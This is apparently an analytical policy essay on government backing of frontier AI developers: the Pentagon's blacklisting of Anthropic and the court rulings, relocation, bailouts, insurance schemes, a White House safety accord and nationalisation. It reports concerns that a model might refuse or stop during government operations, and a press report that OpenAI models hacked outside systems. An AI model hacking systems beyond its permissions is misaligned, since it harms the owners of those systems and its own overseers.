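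Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier as a danger to its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude as either dangerous or indispensable. These threats are consistent only as responses to a fear of abandonment, since a government that cannot be sure of a supplier may want either to force it to keep supplying or to stop using it.

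Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during those six months. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. His formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and told him "we are very close here".

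Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said the Pentagon had agreed to prohibit domestic mass surveillance and to keep humans responsible for the use of force. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". If Altman described the terms accurately, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to letting a supplier decide what they meant. The deal also gave the Pentagon another supplier, which made Anthropic's refusal much less damaging to it.

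### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The older law concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The District Court, which had suspended the government's measures in March, ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition, because the law covers hidden sabotage and Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. It also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government publicly and had given the company no prior hearing. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

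The newer law, from 2018, refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person" and does not mention an adversary. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law two to one. It held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's opinions. It also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but they give opposite accounts of why the government acted.

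The danger the appeal court described is abandonment. The majority observed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over a military operation abroad had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses the Pentagon believed its contract allowed.

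The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. On this view, a refusal that a developer has trained into its model is as bad as a cut-off, because either one can leave a soldier without help in the middle of an operation.

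The incidents behind the fear were fairly minor. According to the District Court, Claude refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to it. Michael had a better argument in a December 2025 meeting, where he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander might have had to wait for Anthropic's permission.

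Anthropic also cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, which nobody disputed. The government first warned that Anthropic might turn Claude off during an operation, but later argued only that it might tamper with a future version. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it. A developer could still abandon a customer slowly by withholding new models, since old ones soon fall behind, but the customer would have time to find a replacement.

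At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to be wary of AI in general, but a poor one for excluding only Anthropic, because the government conceded in the other case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

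Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The judges disagreed over whether Anthropic fell within the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. The majority answered that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

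Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The concern about unchecked power has some merit outside AI, since any supplier that insists on a contract term might leave the government unsure of its help. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

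It is harder to say which side was exploiting the other's dependence. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to hold the armed forces hostage, and the Pentagon did depend on Claude enough to want six months to remove it. But Anthropic asked for nothing new, since the two exclusions had applied from the start. The Pentagon wanted different terms after Anthropic had built a special version and gone through 18 months of vetting, and it threatened the company's other business to get them. In the Pentagon's defence, GenAI.mil was a new deployment, and a customer may ask for new terms when it buys something new. Still, Anthropic kept offering to help the Pentagon stop using Claude, which it would be unlikely to do if it planned to exploit the Pentagon's dependence.

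### What a developer can take with it

Anthropic voiced its objections, first in negotiations and then in court, and did not try to leave the United States. Leaving would have been hard, because a frontier developer can move only some of what it needs.

| Asset | How easily it moves | What can hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Copied in minutes or hours | Export rules, and the need for chips to run them |
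| Staff | Within months, if they agree to go | Visas, families, rivals' offers, exit bans |
| Legal seat | Within months, mostly by paperwork | Tax law and government review of foreign takeovers |
| Data centres | Not at all | Land, buildings, power supply and long leases |
| Advanced chips | Easy to ship, if the law allows it | American export licences |
| Capital | Quickly in principle | Investors who are also suppliers, or whose own governments object |

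A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a developer could send abroad in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. A developer that moved its weights abroad would have only its current model, and would still need a great many chips there to serve customers and train the next one.

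Staff can move quickly, and sometimes together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft. But Microsoft already had the chips, and the employees would not have had to change country. If a developer moved abroad, staff who did not want to emigrate could join a rival at home, so the move might strengthen its domestic competitors.

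Moving a company's legal seat abroad may achieve less than it appears to. If an American company creates a new foreign parent and its former shareholders own at least 80 per cent of that parent, the United States generally still taxes it as an American company. A sale to a foreign buyer avoids this, but the US government can review the sale and block it on national security grounds.

Computing power ties a developer down most. OpenAI's spending commitments of roughly $1.4 trillion are largely for data centres, which nobody can move. American export rules still apply to advanced chips once they are abroad, and also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A developer that moved to Britain could probably still buy these chips, but one that moved to the Gulf would need the American government's permission, and one that moved to China probably could not get the best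 ones. Investment also ties developers down. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, so Anthropic could not easily leave the country without their consent.

Relocation is therefore most plausible for a small company that rents its computing power and has few government customers, and least plausible for the large developers whose departure a government would fear most.

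### Manus and the limits of a new address

Manus, a company that makes AI agents, came close to a pure test of relocation. It is not a frontier developer and has built its agents on other companies' models, including Claude, so it had no large data centres to leave behind. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025 and turned it into a Singapore company that summer, laying off staff in China (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

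Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon afterwards, and Meta said the deal complied with the law. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review. Around the end of April, Beijing blocked the deal on national security grounds and ordered the companies to undo it.

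Meta and Manus complied with China's order to reverse their deal. From the beginning of June, Meta kept Manus and its staff out of Meta's internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again, and told some users that it would delete whatever they had created since the sale. It explained that it had to satisfy regulators "in specific parts of the world" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). By September its original founders were running it again (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

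Manus remained within Beijing's reach after moving its legal seat to Singapore. China still had power over the founders when they were in the country, and it probably had some over Meta, which earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024. That is roughly nine times what Meta paid for Manus, so defying the order could have cost Meta far more than giving up the company.

However, Beijing let Manus move and intervened only when an American company bought it. The case is therefore better evidence that a state will stop a rival power from acquiring a developer than that it will stop a developer from relocating. This fits Snyder's observation that a protector may need little from an ally and still refuse to let the adversary have it. The case does not show what Beijing would do if DeepSeek, which matters much more to China, tried to move to Singapore and stay independent.

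### Threats and invitations

Developers have threatened to leave foreign markets more readily than they have moved out of their home countries. In May 2023, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, called this blackmail. Two days after his London remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

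Altman was threatening to cut off service, not to relocate, since OpenAI had its headquarters in San Francisco. The final Act still imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed, opened more European offices and signed the code of practice in 2025. The threat may have helped OpenAI's lobbying for a milder law, but many other companies and governments were lobbying too, so it is hard to tell how much it helped.

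Threats of smaller withdrawals are more credible because the developer would lose less business. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A developer that withholds one product can put some pressure on a regulator and still serve its other customers in that market.

Governments can also invite a rival country's developer to move. After Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2026 that British officials had prepared proposals to attract the company, including a larger London office and a second stock market listing. Neither would have moved its headquarters, its main data centres or its legal seat. If British officials had judged correctly what Anthropic might accept, even a developer in open conflict with its own government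 was more likely to expand abroad than to relocate.

The invitation could still give Anthropic more influence at home. A developer with a large foreign office can hire there instead of in California and move people gradually if relations get worse. American officials would have some reason to consider this, though nothing in the two court rulings suggests that it affected the dispute.

### How governments hold on to developers

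China has acted more directly than the United States to keep people from leaving. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Such restrictions help China hold on to people, who are otherwise the easiest asset to lose. They may also backfire, because a founder who expects an exit ban once the company becomes valuable has a reason to leave while it is still small. Other Chinese founders may have learned from the Manus case to start their companies abroad so that they never have to relocate.

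The American government has relied more on its power over products. The Defense Production Act would have let Hegseth try to compel service, although a court might have had to decide whether the law can force a company to remove a model's limits as well as deliver the model. The government also tried to control how Anthropic left, demanding six more months of service just after calling the company a danger to national security.

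A short-lived order from Washington in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. The order protected the United States from losing control of the models, but it made other countries fear abandonment. A British or Japanese ministry that depended on the models could have lost them without being in any dispute, and against the developer's wishes. Foreign governments now have to consider both whether an American developer wants to keep serving them and whether Washington will allow it.

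The same measures can make a partner more likely to look for a way out. In Hirschman's terms, blocking exit does not by itself improve voice. A developer that can neither leave nor get its complaints heard may do only what its contract requires and withhold what the contract cannot specify, such as its best engineers or early warning of a model's faults.

### When the government leaves first

In the clearest case of abandonment between a state and a frontier developer in 2026, the state abandoned the developer. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic, which had offered to keep supplying it on the existing terms.

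The company feared that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. According to the District Court, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence. In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed the risk of financial harm to one company, which it called "relatively contained", against the needs of a military at war, and refused to suspend the designation.

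Such a threat can reduce a developer's care even if no one has promised to cover its losses. Suppose a limit on how customers use a model lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, which is worth $10 million to the developer. If keeping the limit means losing a government contract worth $50 million in profit, a developer interested only in money will drop the limit. This is the value effect in reverse, because the developer loses its backing for taking a precaution instead of for having an accident. The Pentagon would reply that it has its own rules and commanders to prevent misuse, so a supplier's limit may add little safety. That could be true of some limits, but a developer may know better than its customer where its model fails.

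Anthropic kept its two limits despite the threat. Other developers may have drawn a different lesson, especially since Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Government contractors' trade associations told the California court that their members feared the same treatment.

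The break was only partial on both sides. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, its new model, and Amodei discussed working with the White House. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos weeks after Trump told every agency to stop using the company's technology.

Anthropic also survived the loss. In late September Reuters still described Anthropic's planned stock market listing as "highly anticipated". The California court helped by blocking the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, and the company still had a large private business. A smaller developer that sold mainly to the armed forces would have found it much harder to refuse.

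## Terms of backing that limit risk without driving developers away

Firm support gives a developer a reason to stay with its government, but it also covers more of the developer's mistakes and commits the government to more of the developer's disputes. Strict terms reduce those dangers but make the developer more likely to leave. This is the same tradeoff as in Snyder's dilemma, except that a government can also pass laws that bind the developer.

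A developer can escape a contract more easily than a law. Suppose a government contract earns a developer $600 million a year, but its safety conditions cost $1 billion a year. The developer will turn the contract down and carry on without the conditions. If a law imposes the same cost on every developer in the country, the developer has to comply or move abroad. If moving would cost $15 billion in abandoned data centres and lost customers, the move would take fifteen years to pay for itself. A government can therefore attach only conditions that cost a developer less than the support is worth, but it can impose much stricter requirements on a large developer by law. It can't be as strict with a small developer that rents its computing power, because moving would cost that developer less.

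A government can also change the kind of support it gives without giving less. Suppose a developer has a 5 per cent chance each year of an accident that costs it $1 billion, and the state has promised to pay half. That promise is worth $25 million a year to the developer. If the state pays a flat $25 million a year instead, the developer is just as well off on average and has no more reason to leave than before. But a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point will save the developer an average of $10 million a year instead of $5 million. The exchange doesn't always work, because a flat payment will not save a company from a loss that would bankrupt it. The developer must also receive the money whether or not it wins the race, or the payment will increase the reward for winning.

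Diplomatic support can have conditions too. More than half of the deterrent alliances that Benson counted promised help only if an outsider started the conflict. Similarly, a government could contest a foreign rule but leave the developer to pay any fine for breaking it. X would have had to pay its fine from the European Commission even while Washington attacked the law behind it. This condition would give a developer less reason to start a wider quarrel, though it would not have prevented this one, since American officials wanted it anyway.

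### Sharing losses and charging for cover

The simplest remedy for moral hazard is to leave part of the loss with the developer. In the illustrative race, the risk of an accident is 1.25 per cent with no cover, about 2.2 per cent when the state pays a quarter of the loss, and 5 per cent when it pays half.

It also matters which part of the loss the developer keeps. If the state pays everything above the first $1 billion, the developer has full financial reason to prevent a $500 million accident but none to stop a $5 billion accident from growing into a $10 billion one. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil would start insurance cover only once an accident had used up all the company's assets. Victims would still receive compensation, and the owners would have as much to lose as they would without insurance.

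Governments can also charge developers for backing, but this makes a developer more careful only if the price depends on its care. Zeckhauser's merchant skipped a safer shipping method that cost an extra $5,000 because an insurer covered 80 per cent of a $1 million loss. If the insurer can see which method the merchant uses, it can charge $24,000 for the ordinary one and $16,000 for the safer one. The safer method then saves the merchant $8,000 on the premium and $2,000 in expected losses, so it is worth the extra $5,000. With a flat premium of $20,000, the merchant would still skip it. America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has the same weakness as a flat premium, because most of its money comes from a fixed tax per barrel that careful and careless companies pay at the same rate.

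A government can also charge for its backing by taking a share of the company's gains. In 1980 the United States guaranteed $1.2 billion of loans to the carmaker Chrysler and received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Chrysler recovered, and in 1983 it paid $311 million to buy the warrants back. This kind of charge cannot push a struggling company into bankruptcy, since it costs nothing unless the shares rise. It also leaves the owners with less of the gain if the company succeeds. The 5 per cent stake that OpenAI reportedly offered would also reduce the owners' gain, but it would not be payment for any stated guarantee, so lenders could only guess what the government owed in return.

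### Why a refusal may not be believed

American politicians of both parties have promised not to rescue AI companies. Quartz noted in 2025 that the White House and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, agreed on this. In October 2026, two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, proposed a nonbinding resolution calling for failing AI companies to go through bankruptcy (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). The resolution had 13 sponsors and rejected the emergency measures that the government used in 2008 and 2020. Democrats won the House days later, and Waters will probably chair its Financial Services Committee (Manríquez, 2026, *‘Let Them Fail’*).

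On 19 November the Democratic senator Adam Schiff published "No AI company is too big to fail" in *The Wall Street Journal*. Schiff (2026) summed it up by saying Congress must make clear "there will be no taxpayer-funded bailout". He also planned a Senate resolution against rescuing "wealthy investors taking speculative bets on the AI boom", according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

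Lenders and managers may still doubt these promises because of time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce in advance may no longer be the best one to carry out later. Suppose a government could save a failing developer for $50 billion, and its collapse would cost the economy $200 billion. Promising in advance to refuse makes sense because it discourages reckless borrowing. But once the developer is failing, keeping the promise costs $150 billion more than breaking it. The government will keep its promise only if it values its reputation with future borrowers at more than $150 billion.

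On 29 September 2008 the US House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, and the Dow Jones share index fell 7 per cent that day. Four days later the House passed a revised version. New Consensus, an American think tank, argues that this rescue and those of three banks in 2023 created an implicit promise to save large companies from their own decisions. But the 2023 rescues protected depositors while the banks' shareholders lost nearly everything, so the implied promise to owners was much weaker than the one to depositors.

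The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by Matthew Scherer, tries to rebut the case for an AI rescue in advance. Scherer argues that the industry is not vital to the economy or strategically important, that its collapse would spread less than a banking collapse, and that other policies could deal with the damage. He also distinguishes overt bailouts, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, from covert ones, such as relief from taxes or legal duties. A government could refuse every overt bailout and still keep a developer in business with tax relief or generous contracts.

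Some of Scherer's own evidence makes it harder to believe that the government would refuse a rescue. In March 2026 eight American technology companies made up 36 per cent of the S&P 500 share index, and about 60 per cent of Americans owned shares. David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, but a few weeks later he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth, adding, "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." Scherer takes this as a hint that a rescue might follow. Sacks may only have been arguing for light regulation, but a lender who read his comments would have some reason to expect help in a crash.

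*AI Isn't Too Big to Fail* (Schiff, 2026) contains the same tension. It warns that if technology companies cannot repay their investors, "a financial crisis may be on our hands". A more severe crisis would make it harder for Congress to do nothing.

A government can make its refusal to rescue a developer more believable by raising the political risk of a bailout or reducing the economic damage from a failure. The resolutions raise the political risk a little, because their sponsors would look foolish if they later voted for a bailout. Reducing the damage is probably more effective. Large American banks lost much of their implicit guarantee after reforms that required them, among other things, to plan for their own orderly collapse. A government could likewise require a frontier developer to plan how other companies would take over its models, data centres and essential customers.

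In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht gives some reasons to think such a plan could work. Another company could use most of OpenAI's chips and staff, whereas a failed car factory is much harder to repurpose. Many of OpenAI's commitments are also for unbuilt data centres. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, while the carmakers that Washington rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many in Michigan, a swing state. A bailout would also be unpopular. The government rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 for its military value, but Leicht doubts that OpenAI could rely on that argument after a crash, because the crash would suggest that AI was worth less than its supporters had claimed.

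### Vagueness and spare suppliers

A government can decline to say whether it would rescue a developer, a policy central bankers call constructive ambiguity. A developer that is unsure of help should take more care than one that is certain of it, and the government remains free to act in an emergency. In the illustrative race, suppose managers see an even chance that the state will pay half the cost of an accident. If they care only about averages, they act as though it will certainly pay a quarter, so the risk is about 2.2 per cent. That is lower than under a firm promise but higher than under a refusal they believe.

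Leicht's account of the "backstop" episode suggests that vagueness about backing may help the developer more than the government. OpenAI gained from an unspoken impression that Washington would not let it fail, which reassured investors and gave officials a reason to keep supporting the company. When its finance chief mentioned a backstop openly, the White House had to answer, and refused. Vagueness also leaves managers to estimate their company's chance of rescue, and Trout notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that technology founders tend to be overconfident.

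A government would probably do better to be vague about only some losses. It could rule out paying for a developer's own accidents but leave open what it would do in a general financial crash. Cordella and Levy Yeyati's result on bank rescues similarly favours help for bad luck but not for risks that the owners control.

Buying from several developers makes any refusal to rescue one of them more credible, because the government can do without it. It also limits hold-up. In the earlier example, a ministry would pay up to $30 million extra to avoid switching models. If spending $5 million to keep its software compatible with a second model cuts the switching cost to $10 million, its supplier can demand $20 million less. The Pentagon had this advantage when it broke with Anthropic, because OpenAI was ready to replace it.

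This remedy has two weaknesses. Several developers could fail at once, and Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could collapse without bringing down much of the industry. More competitors may also intensify the race, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found. A government can reduce that danger by keeping existing developers as alternative suppliers and not paying new ones to enter.

### The Price-Anderson Act

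The United States has already had to decide how to back a dangerous industry, nuclear power. In the 1950s insurers would not cover nuclear power stations for the largest accidents, and manufacturers told Congress they would not risk their companies on a single reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the private insurance available, promised government money for damage beyond that coverage, and capped total liability. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with payments from the operators.

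The Act now works in layers. These are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures for large power reactors, of which there are about 95.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator's private insurers, in return for premiums paid in advance | $500 million |
| Second | Every operator, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, nearly $16 billion in all, at no more than about $25 million per reactor a year |
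| Beyond the cap | Nobody has a fixed duty to pay; Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is needed | Not fixed |

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. Private insurance pays the first $500 million, and reactor operators pay the remaining $9.5 billion in a second layer, at $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. Each operator therefore has a strong reason to care how the others run their plants. But an operator pays only about 1 per cent of the second layer if the accident is its own, so this layer alone does little to make it careful at its own plant. The prospect of losing its reactor is a more direct incentive.

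The second layer did not lead operators to police one another effectively until after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as Trout observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* They then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and a mutual insurer, which its customers own. The insurer accepts only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute once forced out a plant owner's top managers by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. This worked because the regulator can revoke a licence.

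Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators pay nothing to insure against damage above it. The Fukushima accident of 2011 has cost Japan well over $100 billion, many times the American cap. The size of the subsidy depends on how often such accidents happen. If a reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that did $100 billion of damage beyond the cap, the cap would be worth $1 million a year to its operator. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor a year under the 1988 version of the Act. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated only about $600,000.

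The cap also matters less than it seems to, because a bankrupt operator could not pay unlimited damages anyway, and the shared layer may raise more money than the operator's own assets would. Japan set no cap on what Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, had to pay, but the state still rescued the company. The government set up a fund to help it pay compensation, and in 2012 took control of it by buying ¥1 trillion of new shares. Existing shareholders kept a reduced stake, and lenders did not have to write off their loans.

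A similar scheme for AI would work differently because there are so few frontier developers. With six members, a developer that caused $12 billion of damage beyond its own insurance would pay a sixth of that, $2 billion, so it would have more reason to be careful than a reactor operator has. But its five rivals would also pay $2 billion each, so the shared payments would not set it back in the race. A scheme for racing companies would need to charge the developer at fault more than the others.

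### Insurance as a way to regulate developers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm overall despite moral hazard. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, and pay for safety research. If these efforts prevent more harm than the cover encourages, customers end up more careful than they would be without insurance. Trout works for an AI insurer, so he has an interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the research.

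A common argument for requiring insurance is that a company too poor to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to prevent it. Trout tested this argument with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid, since their net assets and revenues were in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups, probably including Mistral and Cohere, could not. Anthropic and OpenAI might have survived by raising more money, unless the accident frightened their investors away.

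Those finances date from mid-2025, and the two largest start-ups have grown much larger since. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The Associated Press put Anthropic's initial public offering in November at about $81 billion. Either company could now probably pay $20 billion, though neither could pay for damage in the trillions.

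However, being able to pay for accidents does not make a developer careful. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He came to think that developers' inability to pay mattered less than the race for market share, the fact that safety research partly benefits rivals, and the damage that one company's accident could do to the industry's reputation.

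He therefore proposes compulsory insurance for a few leading developers, with at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The developers could not use captives, which are insurers that they own, because a captive has little reason to challenge its parent. Ideally they would form a mutual. If they did not, the government could require the insurance industry to pool the risk and cover them. Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. Even at 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which is unlikely to drive a company of OpenAI's size out of the country.

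Insurers would have trouble comparing developers' safety, because the developers employ nearly all the experts. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect insurers to use crude measures instead, such as the size of a company and where customers use its models. Trout accepts much of this but replies that premiums based on size would still discourage developers from deploying models too widely, and that insurers can refuse cover to companies that lack particular safeguards. Cyber insurers, for instance, require customers to use more than a password to log in.

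Insurers have also dealt badly with unforeseen dangers, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the pandemic. Reactor operators already had liability insurance at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. These cases suggest that insurance works best alongside a regulator, as it now does in nuclear power, and is a poor replacement for one.

### The White House Accord

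Making support depend on audits directly addresses the problem that a government cannot see how careful a developer is. Suppose a developer receives support worth $500 million a year and will lose it if it fails an audit. If skipping a precaution raises its chance of failing by ten percentage points, the precaution is worth $50 million to the developer. A precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point is worth only $10 million. Audits can therefore provide a stronger incentive than accidents, which are rare. But they can also drive away careful developers, who may fail through an auditor's mistake. A 5 per cent chance of that happening is an expected loss of $25 million, so the rules should allow time for appeals and repairs.

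On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
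2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer addresses the risk that executives will ignore safety warnings. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the warnings had gone directly to independent directors, the executives would have found them harder to ignore. The third layer depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. EY, a leading outside auditor, approved Wirecard's accounts for years while money was missing.

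The Accord creates no penalties or new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. As Mascellino describes them, the four layers do not make any contract, tax credit or rescue depend on a good audit, so a developer that failed one would lose only some reputation. The nuclear industry's inspectors, by contrast, have a regulator behind them that can close a plant. Under Gan's model, the Accord would also leave the speed of the race unchanged.

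The signatories disagree about what should follow. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Schiff had argued two weeks earlier that companies should not regulate themselves. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for a law to put independent monitors inside every AI company, including those that would never volunteer.

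The task force that Trump announced in October has since gone somewhat further by giving developers until the end of December to hire outside auditors. Whether this changes developers' behavior will depend on how the government treats those that miss the deadline or ignore their auditors. So far, the government has been more willing to punish a supplier for keeping a precaution, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, than for lacking one.

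### Public ownership

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, goes much further. If the market turned against the leading developers, it would split each failed company in two. National laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, and public utilities would run the computers. A public laboratory would not have to impress investors, so it could cooperate with others instead of training ever larger models to beat them. Public ownership would therefore shrink the prize in the illustrative race.

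The prospect of a takeover could itself act as a guarantee. Schneier and Sanders say that the companies are "too valuable to let die", which would reassure lenders, but also rule out a "golden parachute" for executives and investors. If that includes lenders, a takeover would be much like a bankruptcy in which the state bought what was left, and it would encourage little extra risk beforehand. But if the state took over a failed developer's debts, as it might to calm the markets, lenders would have no reason to charge a reckless developer higher interest. The effect on risk-taking therefore depends more on who loses money than on whether the new owner is public or private.

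The guarantee would probably become stronger after the takeover. A government would find it very hard to let its own laboratory close, and the state-owned firms Kornai described cared less about costs because they counted on help. Among the protected banks that Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel studied, only the publicly owned ones seemed to take more risk. Ownership could also worsen entrapment, because a state can often disclaim a private company's intrusion into a foreign network but would have much more trouble disclaiming one by its own laboratory.

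Governments have many options short of ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a gradual path in which developers would first have to report on their models and computing power. The government might then require permission for some releases, and later reserve computing power for itself. Seizure would come only after these steps had failed or in a crisis. The article predicts that the United States will stop well short of seizure and treat developers much as it treats arms manufacturers, which remain private but need security clearances and give the government priority in an emergency.

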